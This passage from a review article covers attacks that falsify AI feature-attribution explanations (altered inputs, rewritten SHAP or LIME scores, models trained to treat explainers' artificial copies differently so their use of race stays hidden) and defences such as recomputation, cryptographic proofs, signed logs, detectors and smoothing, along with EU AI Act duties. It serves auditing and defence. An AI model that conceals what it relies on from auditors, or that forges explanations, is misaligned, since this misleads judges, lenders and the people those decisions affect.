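where $h$ is the gradient scaled to length one, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The distance $d_g$ between the two inputs is measured along the surface, so it can be long even if the inputs look almost identical. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound becomes infinitely large. This allows explanations to change abruptly, but does not prove that they will. Dombrowski and colleagues also used the bound to design a defence.

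Suppose a model outputs the larger of two numbers, one for criminal record and one for age, so its function has an edge where the two are equal. For a defendant with 1.00 for criminal record and 0.99 for age, the gradient scores are 1 for criminal record and 0 for age. Changing the numbers to 0.99 and 1.00 reverses these scores, while the output remains 1.00.

The same change barely affects SHAP. With a reference of zero for both features, the score for record falls from 0.505 to 0.495 and the score for age rises from 0.495 to 0.505, because SHAP compares outputs over a wider range instead of measuring the slope at one point. Results about gradients therefore do not necessarily apply to LIME and SHAP. However, Slack and colleagues cite experiments by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in which tiny changes to the input drastically changed LIME and SHAP explanations. The random forests in Li and Yin's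 recidivism and income tasks have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an adversary could not use this search on them.

To use the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, an attacker must be able to edit the input and have access to the network's internal calculations. The later attack by Pesce and colleagues does not require that access. Dombrowski and colleagues mention that their attack could harm a doctor who relies on the explanation. They compared the images numerically and by eye, but did not show them to doctors or measure any effect on decisions.

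An adversary could combine their method with Li and Yin's by using a behaviour model to find scores that lead people to a chosen decision, then searching for an altered input whose explanation matches those scores. The explanation program would produce the misleading chart itself, so nobody would have to tamper with the display. Neither study tested this combination.

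## Ways to detect or prevent altered explanations

A defence has to address the stage at which the adversary acts. Recomputing the attribution scores exposes a bar chart whose values were altered, but if a vendor has trained the model to hide its use of race, the recomputed scores will mislead people too.

| What the adversary changes | Main defences | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on display | Recomputation, signed records, statistical detectors | Tests of detectors on falsified explanations of texts |
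| Explanation method or settings | Settings fixed in advance, with proof that the program used them | Cryptographic guarantee and measured costs |
| AI model | Anomaly detection | Tests on three datasets |
| Input | Smoothing and stability checks | Tests on images |

### Recomputing the scores

The most direct way to check a chart is to rerun the explanation program and compare the results. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2022), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, point out that altered explanations are much easier to detect with access to the model, and they recommend laws that give auditors this access.

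The auditor also needs the exact case, the same version of the explanation program and all its settings. For LIME, these include the width $\sigma$, the number of altered copies and the source of the replacement values. For SHAP, the most important setting is the reference group. If the program makes random choices, the auditor also needs its seed, the number from which it generates them. With the same seed and software, LIME creates the same altered copies and returns the same scores, apart from tiny rounding differences, so any larger mismatch is a sign of tampering.

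An auditor who recomputes the scores using only the operator's settings cannot show that those settings were misleading. For example, grouping ages as Ann's lender did would give the same flattering scores. The auditor should therefore also try other settings, including other random seeds, since the operator can pick a convenient one.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by having the bank and the customer choose the seed together. The bank first commits to a secret number. A cryptographic commitment reveals nothing about its content but prevents the sender from changing it later (*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025). The customer then sends a second number, and the program generates LIME's altered copies from the sum of the two, so neither side can steer the result.

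ExpProof also lets the customer check an explanation without seeing the model. The bank commits to the model's weights in advance, and the LIME settings are either public or part of the commitment. With each explanation, the bank sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the private numbers in it. To save time, the proof only verifies that the reported linear model is good enough, rather than repeating LIME's search for the best one. For neural networks and standard LIME, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to create and 0.12 seconds to check.

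A valid proof shows that LIME ran correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME's scores describe the model well. A single committed network could still treat real cases differently from LIME's artificial copies, and its explanations would pass the check.

### Signed records

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes a signed record for every decision. The record links the input, prediction and attribution scores to the model's identifier, the time and the version of the institution's policy. Changing any score in the record would invalidate the signature.

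An operator could still replace an old record and sign the new one. To prevent this, Kareem and Çeliktaş store a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if the record does. A Merkle tree combines these hashes in layers until one hash represents the whole batch. Each batch also includes the previous batch's hash, so rewriting an old record would break the chain of hashes.

Kareem and Çeliktaş say that an auditor needs only about three hashes to check one of 10,000 records. That seems too low if they use an ordinary Merkle tree. Their tree has 32 branches per node, so the auditor would need up to 31 neighbouring hashes at each of three levels, or up to 93 in total. But 93 hashes of the usual size take up only about 3 KB, so the check would still require little data.

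A more serious limit is that the scheme assumes an honest issuer. If someone alters the scores before signing, the signature will still be valid. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how to rely less on the issuer by running the AI in protected hardware that signs the output. Outsiders can then verify that the hardware loaded the approved model and that nobody changed the output afterwards. Signatures also need supporting institutions. According to *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), signatures become meaningful in practice only when people can establish who signed and monitor a public record.

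Even an accurate record of the explanation does not help if nobody compares it with what appears on the screen. A script could redraw the bars in the judge's browser and leave the signed record untouched. *DeFi TrustBoost* (2025) describes storing a hash of the explanation's image file as well as its text, which would reveal later changes to the stored image. To protect what the judge sees, a program outside the adversary's control would have to verify the record and draw the chart from it.

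### What SHAP's total can reveal

Exact SHAP scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, so anyone who knows both can check the total. In the income task, if the model gives a person a 0.62 probability of earning more than $50,000 and the average prediction is 0.24, the seven scores must sum to 0.38.

The check is one equation with seven unknowns, so an adversary can choose six scores freely and calculate the seventh. If the total must be 0.38 and the six add up to 0.90, the seventh has to be −0.52. The check is still stricter than Li and Yin's consistency constraint, which any positive total would satisfy here. Their search does not aim for the exact total, so most of its charts would probably fail the check. But an adversary could easily fix them. For example, if the scores sum to 0.10, adding 0.04 to each of the seven gives the required total.

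The prediction and the average also have to come from a source the adversary cannot change. If the model outputs a probability, another check is whether every SHAP score lies between −1 and +1, because learning one feature cannot change a probability by more than 1.

When SHAP fills in unknown features from a reference group, each feature's scores average zero over that group, because comparing Ann with Bob gives each feature the opposite score from comparing Bob with Ann. An auditor with charts for the whole group could therefore catch an adversary who raises everyone's score for gender, but not one who raises it for women and lowers it for men by the same total amount.

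### Allowing for LIME's random variation

LIME's scores don't have to add up to a set total, so a reader can't use the sum to check them. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows two runs of LIME that highlighted different parts of the same image. So if a chart gives a score of 0.25 and a new run gives 0.18, the difference could come from sampling or tampering.

An auditor who has the model and settings but not the seed can run LIME another $N$ times and check whether the displayed chart is unusual. Number the displayed chart 0 and the new ones 1 to $N$. For each chart $j$, calculate

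$$T_j = \sum_i \frac{(e_{ji} - \bar e_i)^2}{s_i^2},$$

where $e_{ji}$ is the score of feature $i$ in chart $j$, and $\bar e_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature's scores across all $N+1$ charts. If the displayed chart came from an ordinary run, its $T$ is equally likely to have any rank. With 99 new runs, the auditor can flag the chart if its $T$ is among the five largest, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

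Gan and colleagues instead calculate a confidence interval for the median of repeated explanations. That interval is too strict for this purpose because it narrows with more runs, while unaltered explanations still vary just as much from one run to the next.

At a 5% false alarm rate, one flagged chart is weak evidence, but 25 flagged charts out of 200 would be strong evidence, because only about ten should occur by chance. The test will still miss changes no larger than LIME's own variation, and it will often miss an operator who ran LIME several times and chose the most convenient result. Using four times as many altered copies per run would roughly halve that variation, and keeping the seed would make the test unnecessary.

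### Finding false explanations without the model

An auditor without access to the model may still be able to detect deception from a collection of the model's decisions and explanations. Schneider and colleagues tested this with film reviews and scientific abstracts, using explanations that give scores to the words that supported a classification. They falsified explanations by removing the scores of certain words or multiplying every score by a random factor between $1-k$ and $1+k$.

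Their first detector learns from labelled examples of honest and false explanations. When the changes were very small, its accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. For larger changes, its accuracy exceeded 90%. Someone has to label the examples correctly, although the detector often still did better than guessing when 32% of the labels were wrong.

The second approach needs no labels. Schneider and colleagues trained 35 substitute models on the recorded decisions and computed unaltered explanations for each. The explanations being checked are suspect if they differ from the average much more than the substitutes' explanations do. This worked reliably for random factors with $k = 0.8$. At that setting, a typical (root-mean-square) change is $0.8/\sqrt{3}$, or 46% of the original score, so an adversary could make smaller but still considerable changes without being caught.

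Schneider and colleagues also prove that some deception is undetectable without knowledge of the subject. If a system consistently swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" and gives matching explanations, only someone who knows what the animals look like can detect the deception.

They also tested people. The 140 participants in the analysis saw reviews with either the model's real classification or a false one, each with an explanation that supported it. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the classification was correct was 3.74 for real classifications and 3.58 for false ones. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it may reflect people's understanding of the reviews rather than an ability to recognise false explanations.

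Li and Yin's manipulated scores start from random numbers, so they should be fairly easy to distinguish from genuine ones. An adversary who started from the genuine scores and used a behaviour model to find the most effective small changes would be harder to catch. No one appears to have tested these detectors on either case.

### Exposing a model that hides what it uses

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) presents a detector for models that treat real cases differently from the artificial copies made by LIME or SHAP.

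The auditor first collects real records and the model's decision on each. For every artificial copy, the detector finds the nearest real records and calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}.$$

$d_{\text{same}}$ is a typical distance from the copy to neighbours that received the same decision, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to those that received the other decision. For example, a copy might be at distance 1 from defendants the model labels high-risk and distance 3 from those it labels low-risk. The score is 3/4 if the model labels the copy high-risk, but only 1/4, which is suspicious, if the model labels it low-risk.

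The detector then compares the scores of the artificial copies with those of real records it has not seen. The results below are the area between the two cumulative distributions. A large positive value means that the model treats many artificial copies differently from the real people nearest to them. Two values are given where Carmichael and Scheirer tested two versions of the attack.

| Dataset | LIME, no concealment | LIME, concealment | SHAP, no concealment | SHAP, concealment |
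|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 and 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 and 0.25 |
| German credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Crime in US communities | 0.09 | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 and 0.12 |

A suitable threshold separates every model with an attack from every model without one. For SHAP, the threshold can be anywhere from 0.00 to 0.12, but for LIME it must be between 0.11 and 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer found these ranges using the same results that the thresholds separate. An auditor who had to choose a LIME threshold in advance could easily miss an attack or accuse an innocent vendor.

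A second program repairs the explanations by discarding suspicious copies and generating new ones until there are enough. On COMPAS, the repaired explanations showed that race was an important factor in the decisions, a fact the attack had hidden.

The method assumes that the auditor has realistic records and can send the model many queries without the vendor recognising the audit. Collecting such records can be expensive, although the detector worked almost as well with 10% of the COMPAS data. Carmichael and Scheirer did not consider a vendor who uses the attack only occasionally. Their test models also followed simple rules based on one or two features. A more complicated model may make sharply different decisions about similar people, which could make it look suspicious without any deception. The detector might also miss a network like the one by Dimanov and colleagues, which hides its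 use of gender without needing to recognise artificial copies.

Auditors can run a simpler check on real cases, based on another proof by Schneider and colleagues. If two people differ only in race and the model makes different decisions about them, race must have influenced the decisions, whatever the explanations show. But such pairs may be hard to find, and a model that conceals its use of race might detect a pair that the auditor created by editing a record.

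### Smoothing explanations of altered inputs

Dombrowski and colleagues defend against altered images by using softplus in place of ReLU when they calculate the explanation, which reduces the curvature that the attack exploits. Halving softplus's parameter $\beta$ halves their bound on how far the explanation can change, and they found that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well.

In their experiments, lowering $\beta$ recovered the original explanations from altered images. Attackers who knew about the smoothing could target it directly, but the smoothed explanations were still much harder to manipulate. However, a smoothed explanation describes a slightly different network. For example, with $\beta = 1$, softplus returns 0.69 for an input of zero, where ReLU returns zero.

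SmoothGrad, an older method, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the explanations. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that their method, which replaces ReLU units, is equivalent to SmoothGrad for a network with one layer, and they found similar results for deeper networks. SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50 explanations per image, while their method needs one. But their method works only on neural networks with ReLU units, so it cannot protect the random forests in Li and Yin's income and recidivism tasks.

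Gan and colleagues' method, MeTFA, works with any feature-attribution method. It also adds noise to the input, but averages only the scores near the median, so a few extreme results have less influence. They tested it on 100 images that an attacker had altered to produce a chosen explanation, and measured the average difference per pixel between the resulting explanation and the attacker's target. For one explanation method, MeTFA increased this difference from 0.09 to 0.28, or to 0.17 when the attacker knew about the defence. For another, the difference rose only from 0.145 to 0.167, or to 0.165 when the attacker knew. These figures measure distance from the attacker's target, so they don't establish whether MeTFA recovered the correct explanation.

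Gan and colleagues evaluate stability before an attack by adding noise to inputs and measuring how much each score varies. For example, one could change the age in a defendant's profile by a year and see whether the scores change abruptly. Random changes may miss the one an adversary would find, so a good result is not a guarantee against attack. Stability also differs from fidelity, since a method that gave every feature the same score would be perfectly stable but useless.

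Smoothing and stability tests concern how the program computes the scores. If a script changes the bars after a correct computation, the decision maker never sees the protected scores.

### Protecting the decision maker

People could record their own judgement before they see any advice, then compare it with the recommendation. To isolate the chart's influence, an auditor would need them to answer again after seeing the recommendation and a third time after seeing the chart.

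For example, suppose the charts change judges' answers in 40 cases with Black defendants and 40 with white defendants, and the AI made the same recommendation in all of them. If 28 of the changes for Black defendants but only 12 of those for white defendants are towards "will reoffend", the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Unaltered charts could produce the same pattern if the two groups' records differed, so the auditor would still have to recompute the scores.

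Li and Yin suggest educating people about AI explanations before they use them. Training could teach people what a feature score means and how to check SHAP's total, but not how to tell from a chart whether a model relied on age. It might also make them suspicious of unaltered LIME charts, which often seem to contradict the model's recommendation.

Li and Yin also suggest restricting access to interaction data, which would make it harder to train a behaviour model. An outsider could still pay people a small amount for new data, but the restriction could make particular judges or loan officers harder to model. The people who control the display should not have access to the decision logs either.

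No one seems to have tested any of these three measures against manipulated feature attributions. An organisation could also stop showing the chart, so that no one could use it to steer decisions. Decisions might become only slightly less accurate, but the decision maker would have less information about why the model produced its output, and people affected by the decision may have a legal right to an explanation.

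### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. The person harmed can be someone other than the person deceived, so the ban could cover a chart that misleads a judge and harms a defendant. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

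Proving a violation could be difficult. Li and Yin measured a modest average effect, which does not show that a particular judge would have decided differently with an unaltered chart. Secretly steering people towards more accurate decisions might also fall outside the ban if it were unlikely to cause significant harm. A simple script that rewrites scores may not count as an AI system, although a program that chooses the scores with a trained behaviour model probably would.

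The Act imposes further duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in credit scoring, law enforcement and the courts. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, stay alert to overreliance and override the system. Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to alter the system's outputs. The Act does not specifically require signed attribution scores or independent recomputation, but both could help organisations meet these duties.

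Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. The organisation using the system must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not have to provide a feature attribution. This right is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. If the amendments left that date unchanged, the right already applies formally, but it may be hard to enforce before December 2027 because it depends on the postponed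 rules that define which systems are high-risk.
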